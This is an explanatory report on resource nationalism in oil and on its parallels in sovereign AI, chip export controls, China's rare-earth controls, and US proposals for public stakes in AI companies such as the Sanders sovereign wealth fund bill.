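# Resource Nationalism and State Control of AI: Sovereign AI, Computing Power and the Nationalization of AI Companies

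## What resource nationalism is and when states seize oil

Resource nationalism is a state's assertion of control over the natural resources in its territory and the income from them. Oil is the main case. For much of the twentieth century, a loose group of Western companies known as the Seven Sisters dominated the world's petroleum industry. By 2012, state-owned companies controlled between 73 and 95 percent of global oil reserves, according to *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?* (Mahdavi 2014). The higher figure is based on counting all the oil in a country that has nationalized its industry as the state company's, and the lower on counting only the company's share of actual production. Most of the shift to state control happened in the 1970s. Politicians, companies and scholars now argue in similar terms about national computing capacity, export controls on chips and public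 ownership of AI companies, often using oil as the precedent.

Disputes over resources are largely about rent, the income from an asset beyond what it takes to keep it in production. According to figures that Mahdavi cites, extracting a barrel of oil in the early years of Saudi production cost about $0.23 in Saudi Arabia, $0.50 in Venezuela and $1.01 in the United States. If oil sold for just enough to keep the American wells open, about $0.78 of the price of each Saudi barrel was rent, ignoring transport. Foreign companies collected this rent under concessions, contracts that give a company exclusive rights to extract a resource in return for payments to the state. Much of resource nationalism is a dispute over the size of those payments.

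A government that wants more from its oil has several options, most of which leave the company in place. It can raise taxes and royalties, which are charges on each barrel or on its value. It can reopen the contract. A former BP chief executive remarked that every contract in the oil business gets renegotiated, according to a VoxEU summary of research by the economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin. The government can take a minority stake, as Sudan did in 1996 with 15 percent of a foreign consortium. It can limit exports, as the Arab members of OPEC, the organization of oil-exporting states, did in 1973 when they embargoed the United States and a few allies for supporting Israel. It can also found a national oil company, which is owned by the state and holds or runs the country's oil production.

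Nationalization, the transfer of a private company or asset to state ownership with or without compensation, is at the far end of this range. A state can nationalize an asset without issuing a decree. In December 2006, Shell sold Gazprom, the Russian gas monopoly, a stake of half plus one share in the Sakhalin-2 field after a state environmental agency threatened to withdraw the license. In 2007, Venezuela forced out ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips, while Total, Statoil, BP and Chevron gave up their controlling interests to the state company and stayed.

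Ownership and control also do not always go together. Brazil, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates have national oil companies but leave much of the production to other operators under profit-sharing agreements. By contrast, the French state held only a minority of the oil company Elf-Aquitaine from 1995 to 2003, but had a "golden share" that let it outvote the other owners on key decisions.

### The legal claim and the obsolescing bargain

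The legal claim dates from decolonization. In 1952 Chile proposed to the UN Commission on Human Rights that the right of peoples to self-determination should include permanent sovereignty over their natural wealth. After ten years of drafting, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 1803 on 14 December 1962 by 87 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions, according to the official drafting history in the United Nations' *Permanent Sovereignty over Natural Resources*.

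Both host states and investors could find support in the UN General Assembly's *Permanent sovereignty over natural resources* (1962). Under the resolution, peoples and nations have a right to their resources and must exercise it for national development and the well-being of the population. A state may nationalize on grounds of public utility, security or the national interest, but it must pay the owner "appropriate compensation" under its own rules and international law. It must also observe in good faith any investment agreements it has freely entered. The resolution gives no formula for calculating compensation, and disputes over the amount go first to the nationalizing state's courts. Arbitration requires both sides to agree.

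Raymond Vernon, who ran a large research project on multinational companies at Harvard, offered an explanation in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) for why a state uses its right to nationalize in one decade and not in another. He argued that power shifts from a foreign investor to the host state once the investment is sunk and immovable, which he called the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) lays out the logic. Before investing, the company has more bargaining power because it can drill elsewhere and has capital and skills that the host country lacks, so the government offers good terms. The company then spends its money on wells and pipelines that it cannot take away, which gives the government leverage. If the field proves richer than either side expected, the public sees large profits going to a foreign head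 office. Meanwhile, local people learn the business, and the government needs the company less. Once the government judges that the country loses more from the company than it gains, it demands new terms, which can range from a higher tax to a takeover of the whole operation.

The nationalizations of the early 1970s fit the account well, but even in mining a company could protect itself. When Chile nationalized its copper industry in 1971, the American company Kennecott, which had built alliances inside and outside the country, recovered nearly the full value of its investment. Anaconda, another American company, had built no alliances in Chile and received nothing. In Canada the oil multinationals defeated a national energy program by enlisting the US government, moving their rigs abroad and canceling new projects.

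The theory of the obsolescing bargain has done much worse outside natural resources. Eden and colleagues point to studies of manufacturing, especially in high technology, where the bargain mostly did not obsolesce. Factories are smaller and easier to move than oil fields, know-how is hard to copy, and a company that keeps bringing new technology keeps the host dependent on it. The Mexican government was strongest when car companies were seeking entry to its market, and it lost ground as they became part of the economy. Vernon had placed the obsolescing bargain in the natural resource sector. Eden (2000) recounts in *The realist adjusts the sails* that Vernon later widened it to the question any government eventually asks an investor: "What have you done for me lately?" By 1998 he saw rich countries asking the same of multinationals operating there.

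### Iran in 1951 and Saudi Arabia after 1974

Iran and Saudi Arabia both had foreign-run oil industries by the 1940s and produced similar amounts of oil by the end of that decade. Iran nationalized its industry in 1951, while Saudi Arabia began only in 1974 and reached full ownership in 1980.

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, now BP, held the Iranian concession under a 1933 agreement that many members of parliament thought had been imposed on the country. In 1949 the company offered a modest increase in its payments to Iran. Hossein Makki, an opposition member, told parliament that Iran would get seven shillings a ton, while Iraq was negotiating for eighteen and Venezuela received about thirty. Parliament rejected the offer, and Britain refused to consider an even split of profits. In March 1951 the prime minister, Ali Razmara, spoke out against nationalization, and members of the militant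 group Fedayan-e Islam assassinated him within days. On 20 March parliament and the senate passed the nationalization bill proposed by Mohammad Mossadegh, who became prime minister.

Britain answered with a naval embargo on Iranian oil. In 1953 the American and British intelligence services organized a coup against Mossadegh, and the following year the restored Shah handed the industry to a consortium of the new national company and American, British and French firms. Iran thus lost most of the benefit of asserting its right to the oil. Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026) note in *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* that few governments in developing countries tried to reopen an oil contract over the next decade.

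King Ibn Saud also wanted more money, and he got it by negotiating. His government asked Aramco, the American consortium that held the oil concession, whether the income tax it paid to the United States could go to Saudi Arabia instead. Under an agreement of 30 December 1950, Aramco paid the Saudi government enough tax to split revenues evenly, and the government declared all its outstanding claims satisfied. Mahdavi calculates that between 1943 and 1951 the Saudi state received an average of 62 percent of oil revenues and the Iranian state 27 percent. He concludes that Iran nationalized its oil because the division seemed unfair, and that Aramco's willingness to compromise delayed the Saudi takeover by more than two decades.

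Comparing two countries cannot settle the matter, and three explanations fit what happened in Tehran. The offer that Iran's parliament rejected complicates the comparison, because it would have brought the division of revenue close to the Saudi one. Mahdavi attributes the rejection to years of unequal treatment, which had by then made the offer too late. Mahdavi (2020) later gives a different explanation in *Why Nationalize?*, where both governments learned of better terms elsewhere, but the weak Iranian regime nationalized and the strong Saudi one did not. The political economist Bauerle Danzman adds the company's side in *Book Review Roundtable*. An oil company that expects a government to fall has little reason to make concessions to it, so a weak leader may seize the industry because nobody will renegotiate with him.

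### Prices, institutions and waves

The best-known study of these seizures is *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011). It found that governments seized foreign-owned oil producers more often when the oil price was high relative to its long-run trend and when the country's institutions placed weak constraints on the executive. An earlier version, summarized on VoxEU, covered all 73 seizures that the economists could find between 1960 and 2002, and the published article extends the period to 2006. Most of the seizures took place in the 1970s. They almost stopped when prices were low in the 1980s and 1990s, and resumed when prices recovered. The pattern also holds within a single country over time, so it does not merely reflect some countries seizing more than others.

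Mahdavi used a different measure of nationalization, the year in which a state founded a majority-owned national oil company. A regression covering 62 oil-producing countries from 1945 to 2005 estimates each country's chance of nationalizing in a given year. That chance is about 1 percent at average oil prices. It rises to about 4 percent when the price is three standard deviations above its trend, and to just under 5 percent for members of OPEC, membership in which serves as a rough proxy for resource-nationalist politics. It falls from 3 percent under full autocracy to less than 1 percent under full democracy, though Mahdavi rates the support for this effect as weak to modest.

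He also found that nationalizations came in waves. A country was more likely to nationalize in the year after others had done so, especially if they were its neighbors, and the effect faded within a few years. His preferred explanation is that each seizure that goes unpunished makes retaliation against the next one less likely. Imitation may also play a part. When Brazil set up its state oil agency in the late 1930s, its planners cited the Bolivian and Argentine state oil companies as models.

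The record of military interventions lends some support to the idea that fear of retaliation had deterred governments from seizing assets. Paltseva and colleagues date a break to 1967, when American, British and French interventions fell from about 2.4 a year to about one. Expropriations across all industries then rose from around 15 a year to around 40. The rise began six years before the oil price shock of 1973, so high prices cannot fully explain that wave. High prices, the retreat of Western forces and the example of other seizures came close together, and data drawn so heavily from the 1970s cannot fully separate their effects. The return of seizures in the 2000s, when prices were again near 1970s levels, is better evidence that price has an independent effect.

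Each measure has limits. A count of seized foreign companies leaves out tax increases and new contract terms, which are more common ways to take more of the rent, as well as state companies that developed without a seizure. A count of newly founded national oil companies can register a country only once, unless it privatizes and starts again. Saudi Arabia's takeover, which ran from 1974 to 1980, is recorded as a single event in 1974. Uganda's planned company, a holding company with almost no role in production, counts as much as Iran's.

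The regression also mispredicts some cases. It gives the United States a 10 percent chance of nationalizing in 1974, which it never did, and Uganda a 0.28 percent chance in 2012, when the state approved its national oil company. It also misses Iran's nationalization in 1951, because oil was cheap and the Shah's government faced more constraints than most autocracies.

### Why a state takes a field it will run less well

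International oil companies have generally run fields more efficiently than the states that replaced them, so a government should do better to leave the company in place and tax it. Guriev and colleagues built a model to explain why some governments seize the fields instead. The following example is simpler than their model but shows its core argument.

Suppose a company earns 100 a year from an oil field and pays the state a fixed 80, while the state would earn only 70 by running the field itself. In an ordinary year, seizing the field would lose the state 10. If prices double for one year, the state could earn 140 by itself instead of collecting 80, an immediate gain of 60. But it would lose 10 in every later year, and at a discount rate of 10 percent those losses are worth 100 today, so the state waits. If prices triple, the state could earn 210, the immediate gain is 130, and it seizes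 the field. Seizure becomes worthwhile at about 2.6 times the normal price.

| Price that year | State's income under the contract | State's income if it seizes | Gain at once | Later losses, valued today | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 80 | 70 | −10 | 100 | Waits |
| Double | 80 | 140 | 60 | 100 | Waits |
| Triple | 80 | 210 | 130 | 100 | Seizes |

The obvious remedy is a payment that moves with the price. If the company owed 80 percent of its earnings instead of a fixed 80, the state would collect 160 in the double year and 240 in the triple year, more than it could earn alone. Many contracts have had no such clause. Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin argue that enforcement is a deeper obstacle, since the government is both a party to the contract and its enforcer. A company that has paid its 160 cannot be sure of keeping the other 40. It is protected to the extent that the government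 wants efficient production in later years and checks and balances are strong enough to make the government act on that interest.

Changing these numbers shows how the other findings fit in. If the leader discounts the future at 20 percent, the later losses are worth only 50, and seizure is profitable once the price doubles. If compensation or an embargo costs more than 30, seizure is unprofitable even when prices triple, which is why the retreat of Western forces mattered. If the company pays the state only 27, Iran's average percentage share in the 1940s, the state gains from seizure even in an ordinary year, and fear of retaliation is the main thing holding it back.

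To see how companies adjusted, Paltseva and colleagues studied 7,450 oil and gas fields. They compared American, British and French firms with other multinationals, in countries with weak and strong institutions, before and after the break of 1967. In countries with weak institutions, the firms that had lost their military backing delayed production by about three years on average. They interpret the delay as insurance, because a government has more to lose by seizing a field when most of its income from that field is still to come. They estimate that the delays cost each host country over $1 billion a year in revenue, but the governments' share of the rent rose by about 20 percentage points, leaving them better off overall.

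Mahdavi (2020), in *NOCs, Oil Revenues, and Leadership Survival*, a chapter of the book *Power Grab*, finds that nationalization raises the state's take of resource revenue and makes both leaders and their regimes more likely to survive. Weak leaders are the most likely to take over operations as well as ownership, because setting the rate of production lets them raise cash quickly. The damage comes later, when the state company has pumped too fast and spent too little on exploration. Earlier scholars had expected strong leaders to nationalize, since they can better absorb the risks. Reviewers of the book asked for more cases beyond Iran and more attention to rival explanations.

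Oil money can change the state that receives it. A rentier state lives largely on rents and so depends little on taxing its citizens, which gives them less influence over the government. Many political scientists think this helps explain why so many oil exporters are autocracies, but Michael Herb estimated what these countries would look like without oil and found no consistent effect on how democratic they are. Much also depends on how a government uses the income. Norway and Alaska, for example, save part of it in public funds.

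## Sovereign AI, national computing power and chip export controls

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control the chips, data centers, data or models that its use of AI depends on. More than 60 countries have published a national AI strategy, but only a handful have backed it with money for computing power, according to the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026). Governments pursue four different goals, and a country can achieve one without the other three. Some want data centers on their own soil, some want domestic companies to own them, some want a supply of chips and models that no foreign state can cut off, and some want models trained at home.

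### What national programs control

A country can host AI data centers without fully controlling them. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with the United States on a five-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi and on large purchases of advanced Nvidia chips, some of them by G42, an Emirati AI company. That November the US Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The US government still decides how many chips arrive, and American companies are to run much of the campus. Canada committed $2 billion to sovereign AI infrastructure, but American cloud providers, which are subject to American law, operate key facilities, as Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* points out.

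The European Union also wants a say over ownership. On 30 July 2026, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, the EU's supercomputing body, invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories." Each would hold at least 100,000 advanced AI chips and have about four times the power of the largest data centers now running in the EU. Stan's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026) reported that together they would more than double the bloc's AI compute. The projected cost is about €30 billion, a third of it public. Little of that public money is certain, as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains. The EU has committed €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget. Member states must at least match both sums. Governments promise to spend the money on computing time once a site is running, not on construction, and the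 EU's share of those purchases cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing equipment.

EU law requires foreign companies' participation in a gigafactory consortium to be limited or barred where it would harm the EU's strategic interests. EAIF (2026), a European AI association, urged officials to apply the clause rigorously. The rules for customers are looser. Large foreign cloud companies may serve as anchor customers, and the services they sell from a site may fall outside its sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include those whose dominance the program is supposed to reduce. The most advanced chips will be American. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure them, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe’s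 computing capacity*.

Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. In October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December because no offers had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). EuroHPC JU then gave bidders for one of the two lots until 4 February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). In November, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reported that Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton had formed a group to bid. At the launch, EuroHPC JU promised a selection in early 2027 and operation within 18 months, which puts the first sites in 2028 (*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026).

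A supply of AI that no foreign state can cut off is harder to get. In June 2026 a US government order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two most powerful models of the American company Anthropic. Anthropic switched them off for every customer rather than block only some users. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) recounts that British firms that had begun building on the models lost access overnight.

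The *UK AI Hardware Plan* (DSIT, 2026), published the same month by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, promises over £1.1 billion to make the country more independent. It allocates £750 million to a supercomputer that combines several kinds of chip and should start operating in 2030. The £750 million includes £400 million for specialized chips, which gives British designers a chance at large orders. The plan rules out copying every part of the global supply chain and keeps foreign suppliers, so Britain will still depend on them and will at best gain some bargaining power.

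Public computing power is also scarce. In three months, startups applied for more than 67 million hours of chip time, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI, a national supercomputer in Bristol with 5,400 chips, would need about 17 months to supply that much, even if it did nothing else. The government doubled the startups' allocation. Keir Starmer, the prime minister who launched the strategy, resigned on 22 June. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) advised his successor to build sovereignty on national strengths and alliances.

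Singapore has concentrated on models. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) notes that Singapore's SEA-LION family has outperformed leading corporate models on Indonesian languages. South Korean developers also had a political motive, because OpenAI's GPT-4 described the ownership of the Dokdo islands as disputed, which Seoul denies. A domestically trained model can still build on foreign ones. Recent versions of SEA-LION start from models that Google, Meta and Alibaba released for download, which the Singaporean team trains further. This still protects Singapore better than renting access to a model, because nobody can switch off weights that a country has already copied and runs on its own machines.

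### Can a country become an "AI oil state"?

*Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank IAPS, argues that compute, like oil, is scarce, controllable, concentrated, and useful to both economies and armies. By its figures, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. Nvidia has 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. The United States could cut off Japan's oil in 1941, and IAPS points out that advanced chip production is more concentrated than oil production.

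Skeptics answer that better algorithms make chips matter less. In late 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 matched GPT-4 at about a tenth of the training cost. IAPS replies that companies use such savings to train larger models and serve more people, and that none is selling off its chips. That is a good answer about demand, but the figures on concentration are weaker support for the comparison with oil because, as IAPS acknowledges, American export controls partly explain China's low share.

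In *Digital oil*, Russell and McGravey (2025) prefer to compare chips and AI to oil rather than to nuclear development, the more common comparison, because private companies develop them and they have a wide range of public and private uses. Their recommendations lean toward cooperation, including international bodies to oversee trade in the raw materials for chips. IAPS also starts from the oil comparison but focuses more on who can deny compute to others.

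Neither argument tells a government how much compute to buy. Anton Leicht, in *Datacenter Delusions*, written in 2025, proposes four thresholds at which a national build-out becomes useful:

- **Specialized inference.** Inference means running a trained model. A country might want to run at home the systems that handle secret data, manage a power grid or need very fast responses.
- **All domestic inference.** The country no longer depends on foreign data centers for daily use, though it still imports new chips and models. It also has to persuade its companies to use local computing that may cost more.
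- **Specialized training.** The country can train its own models for purposes such as defense, using data it does not want to share.
- **Frontier training.** The country can compete with the best models in the world, which takes enormous amounts of compute and rare talent. Most attempts to catch up have failed.

Each threshold requires different chips and security, so a government that buys chips before choosing a purpose may not reach any of the thresholds. Leicht thought most middle powers were heading for this outcome, because they had plans for 100,000 to 500,000 chips but no estimate of what they needed.

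A state beyond the thresholds is an "AI oil state," with enough compute to export. It could earn rental income, restrict world supply, or help a large economy that had fallen behind, as Qatar did with gas for Germany after Russia invaded Ukraine. Leicht's benchmark is the roughly 5 percent of world oil production that a major oil power controlled in the 2010s. He forecast that the UAE might reach 5 to 10 percent of world compute if everything went well, with about two million H100 equivalents (the H100 is a 2022 Nvidia chip) through 2026. He expected the EU's gigafactories and France's own projects to provide about 2 percent once they came online in early 2027.

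The European date was wrong, since EuroHPC has yet to choose the builders. The Emirati figure also looks too high. If a GB300 is worth two or three H100s, G42's November 2025 authorization covers at most about 100,000 H100 equivalents, a twentieth of the forecast. This excludes chips that American companies run in the country and any later licenses. But the campus's first phase, planned for 2026, was only 200 megawatts. At roughly two kilowatts per chip with cooling, that would power about 100,000 GB300s, or up to 300,000 H100 equivalents. Leicht's more durable point may be that the UAE, unlike many richer buyers, has the energy and political freedom to get chips running quickly.

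### Selling sovereignty

Most countries will have to buy their sovereign AI, and the companies selling it know this. Yew, Creasey and their colleagues compared Nvidia's blog posts on sovereign AI from 2019 to December 2025, along with material from cloud companies and model developers, with the record of American and British oil companies in the Middle East before nationalization.

Older meanings of sovereignty include control over what crosses a border, effective authority at home, freedom from outside powers, and recognition by other states. A seller can provide only one of these while advertising all four. For example, a foreign company's cloud service that keeps European data in Europe helps control what crosses the border, but the foreign company still runs the service.

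Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that every country needs sovereign AI, and the company presents its projects as partnerships that will make its customers AI leaders. Aramco used similar language while it was still American-owned, calling its business in Saudi Arabia the "Arabian-American Partnership." It hired historians and political scientists to produce appealing accounts of its work and presented itself as indispensable to the king's modernization of the country. The monarchy benefited too, because the company's historians helped it press its claims to land. Yew and colleagues see a similar exchange today, in which a government gets to show that it is building national capacity and the supplier gets access to land and electricity. Nvidia, for example, has lobbied the Japanese government to generate more power for AI.

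Yew and colleagues also worry about what customers learn from their suppliers. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India. Its NeMo software for building models is open source, but using it in a commercial product requires a license that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. British oil companies also ran training programs, which made local workers more productive but didn't prepare them to run an oil industry, so oil states still needed foreign experts after they nationalized. Yew and colleagues suggest measuring how much knowledge a supplier passes on. Aramco, now Saudi-owned, already scores its suppliers on local training, research and pay.

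One comparison for cloud companies is the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which responded to disputes over its concession by devising formulas for Iran's royalties. The two sides could then negotiate technical details instead of whether a British company should control the oil at all. Similarly, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which hold two-thirds of the world cloud market, now offer European customers encryption and local storage as "sovereignty controls." The companies can still cut off a customer, and the US CLOUD Act can require them to give data to the US government.

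Much of this argument relies on similarities between oil and AI. Nvidia and Aramco both talked of partnership, but this does not show that Nvidia's customers are getting a bad deal. A royalty formula also differs from encryption because it determines how much money a state receives. Yew and colleagues concede a larger difference, which is that oil companies paid governments for access to a resource in the ground, while AI companies offer to supply the resource. They answer that a supplier can still extract things from its customers, including data, energy and cheap labor. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, paid $21.55 an hour for work in German and $1.43 for work in Telugu.

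The reversed contract shifts leverage to the seller. Under the obsolescing bargain, an oil company lost power once it had invested in another country's wells. A government that buys chips spends its own money, and the seller can withhold the next generation of chips. If that government seized a foreign-owned data center, it would get machines that wear out within years and probably no replacements. Leicht therefore treats seizure as a last resort, worth considering only if a conflict between the United States and China came to depend on who had more compute.

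### Partnership or self-sufficiency

Because few countries could build everything themselves, many advisers recommend partial sovereignty. The World Economic Forum finds that the most successful countries choose layer by layer what to build and what to get from trusted partners. According to Hazell, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described sovereignty in June 2026 as having enough leverage to make one's own choices. France and the UAE signed a partnership of this kind in February 2025. It covers joint investment of up to $50 billion and a one-gigawatt data center in France for Emirati use.

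Just Security offers a precedent from oil. After the 1973 crisis, industrial countries founded the International Energy Agency, whose members had to keep emergency reserves and act together when supplies failed. They became more secure without producing all their own oil. The precedent only partly applies to AI, because computing power cannot be stored. No agreements yet guarantee access to AI in a crisis, either. The June order on Anthropic's models made no exception even for Britain, one of America's closest allies.

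Frazier (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*, distinguishes strong sovereignty, in which every input is domestic, from weak sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some inputs. He fears that strong sovereignty will feed an arms race. He expects governments that treat AI as a security matter to steer development toward approved institutions, and the huge cost to favor companies with ties to the military. Military uses would then crowd out medicine and climate science, research would stop crossing borders, and each country's precautions would give its neighbors a reason to take more. Frazier's evidence is mostly official statements and early policies, so this is a warning about a tendency. His account also suggests that supplier states helped start that tendency, because the American chip rules of January 2025 made other countries doubt whether they could rely on the United States.

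### How American chip controls work

The US Commerce Department sets performance limits for chips and requires a license to send anything above them to certain countries. The controls also cover chips made abroad with American technology, so Washington can regulate processors that TSMC makes in Taiwan. The department first applied such limits to China in October 2022, and Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed within them. When the department tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025, then agreed in July to allow sales.

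The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have extended chip export controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies would have had nearly free access to American chips, most other countries would have faced caps, and about 25 adversaries would have received almost none. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the rule. It issued no worldwide replacement that year. It kept the older license requirements and negotiated large sales directly with governments, including those of the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

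In January 2026, the US Commerce Department began allowing case-by-case approval of exports to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which was one generation behind the best. Exporters had to have the chips tested in the United States and could send China no more than half the volume they sold to American customers. Newer chips remained off limits. The department has revised its chip rules every year since 2022, so these terms may have changed since. The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went further by restricting the use of models as well as the sale of hardware.

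### The government's share of chip sales

In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licenses. The deal produced little because the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying the chips, and that autumn the US government had still not published a regulation to collect the money. In December President Trump announced that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

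The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control statute forbids fees for license applications, which may be why the 25 percent share took the form of an import tariff. Under a proclamation of January 2026, the government charges the duty when chips bound for China enter the United States from Taiwan for testing. As of that month, the tariff had replaced the 15 percent deal as the way to collect a share.

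The charge is closer to an export duty than to a royalty, whatever the law calls it. As with a royalty, the state takes a percentage of the value of each sale, and the company pays because it needs the state's permission. But a royalty compensates the owner of a resource for its depletion, and the US government does not own Nvidia's designs or TSMC's factories.

A share of sales also gives the government a reason to want more of them, whereas an effective ban raises no revenue. If China bought $10 billion worth of H200s, the tariff would raise $2.5 billion, but China would have the chips. Oil states have used both kinds of control. The Arab embargo of 1973 gave up sales to deny oil to certain countries, while royalties raise more when exports grow. US policy on the H200 aims both to raise revenue and to restrict China's access to chips, and the cap on volume limits how far the government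 can favor revenue.

### China's rare earths

China's controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and chipmaking, are resource nationalism in the literal sense. China has about 90 percent of the world's capacity to refine these metals, according to Just Security, so its leverage comes from refining as much as from mining.

China used to control rare earth exports with duties and quotas, which also raised revenue, but dropped both in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, it began requiring licenses to export seven rare earths and magnets that contain them. A magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago car plant for about a week that May. In October, China added five more metals and claimed authority over some products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States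 does with chips. China would review license applications for uses in advanced chips case by case.

After Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October 2025, China suspended the October measures until 10 November 2026. Their return after that date depended on whether the two governments extended the truce. The suspension did not cover the April license requirement.

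## Proposals to nationalize AI companies or give the public a share

The American tariff on chips bound for China takes a cut of sales but doesn't change who owns the companies. In 2026, politicians and AI executives in the United States began to discuss shares in the companies themselves. This debate is often called a debate about nationalization, but people in it have three different aims. Some want income for the public, some want control over the use and release of AI models, and some want the state to own the companies. A government can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, it could earn income from non-voting shares without gaining control, or order a company to withdraw a model without owning any shares.

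### The Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the most detailed plan on 18 June 2026. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would impose a one-time tax on a company once its yearly gross receipts from AI exceed $200 million. The bill defines AI to include data centers, the chips inside them, advanced robotics and any model trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a scale that GPT-4 probably reached in 2023. The tax would therefore apply to Nvidia as well as to frontier labs, which develop the most capable models.

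Companies would pay in stock, issuing new shares until the government held half of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the government, and an investor who had owned 10 percent would then own 5 percent. Each later issue, including stock for employees, would require a matching issue to the government. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them from their AI operations.

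The shares would go into a fund run by seven commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The commissioners would vote the shares and elect as many directors as the votes allowed. Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and solvency, even at the other shareholders' expense. The Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, who often belong to the same party, would draw up all the lists of candidates, though Sanders's office describes the candidates as coming from a bipartisan list. The main safeguard against one-party control is a limit of four commissioners from any one party.

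Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Half the votes are enough to block any proposal that needs a majority, but not to pass one. The bill also bars the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in ways that coordinate how they compete. A vote to slow every lab at once might break that rule, and slowing only one would drive its customers to the others.

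Each year the fund would spend 5 percent of its average market value on direct payments and public services. Sanders's office expects it to hold $7 trillion in stock, which would provide $350 billion a year, or about $1,000 per American. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reported that the fund could not sell its shares, but the bill only prohibits payouts that would require a sale. The commission could still sell shares for other reasons.

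Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends, and acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable. Because the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay their shareholders a total of $700 billion a year for the public to receive $350 billion. That is 5 percent of their market value, about four times the rate large American companies have paid in recent years. The first checks would probably be much smaller than $1,000.

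Kimball (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* that the government would have a reason never to let the companies fail. The bill bars the fund from bailing them out, but Congress could do so with other money. Analysts quoted by The Center Square expect companies to move abroad, but the bill would tax many companies that do as American if they keep the same majority owners or are still managed from the United States.

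It does less about companies not yet founded. A startup with $199 million in AI receipts would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its stock. Investors would know from the start that success would halve their holding, so they would have reason to fund fewer American startups or to prefer foreign ones.

BillTrack50 (2026) lists one sponsor for Sanders's bill and no action since the day he introduced it, when it was referred to the Senate Finance Committee. Roll Call judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027.

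### Trump's and OpenAI's smaller stakes

In early June, President Trump told reporters that he would meet AI companies to discuss giving "pieces" of them to the public, which would become "a partner." He had voluntary stakes in mind, whereas Sanders proposes a compulsory tax. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) puts the value of a 2 percent stake in a $3 trillion company at $60 billion.

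OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been pitching a government stake to officials for months, according to Fortune (2026). On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake and had proposed that other American AI companies do the same. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether the other companies would agree.

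Such a stake would provide little income. Five percent of a $3 trillion company is worth $150 billion, which would pay each American about $22 a year at the payout rate in Sanders's bill.

The benefit to the companies could be larger. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic described OpenAI's offer as a political move to win favor with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Tech Policy Press points out that a small slice of equity may cost a company less than harsh regulation or a forced breakup later. Aramco's 1950 agreement to split its profits evenly with Saudi Arabia seems to have delayed the Saudi takeover, which did not begin until the 1970s.

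A stake also gives the government a conflict of interest. When the offer became public, the White House was deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models. A government that owned part of OpenAI could lose money by delaying a release.

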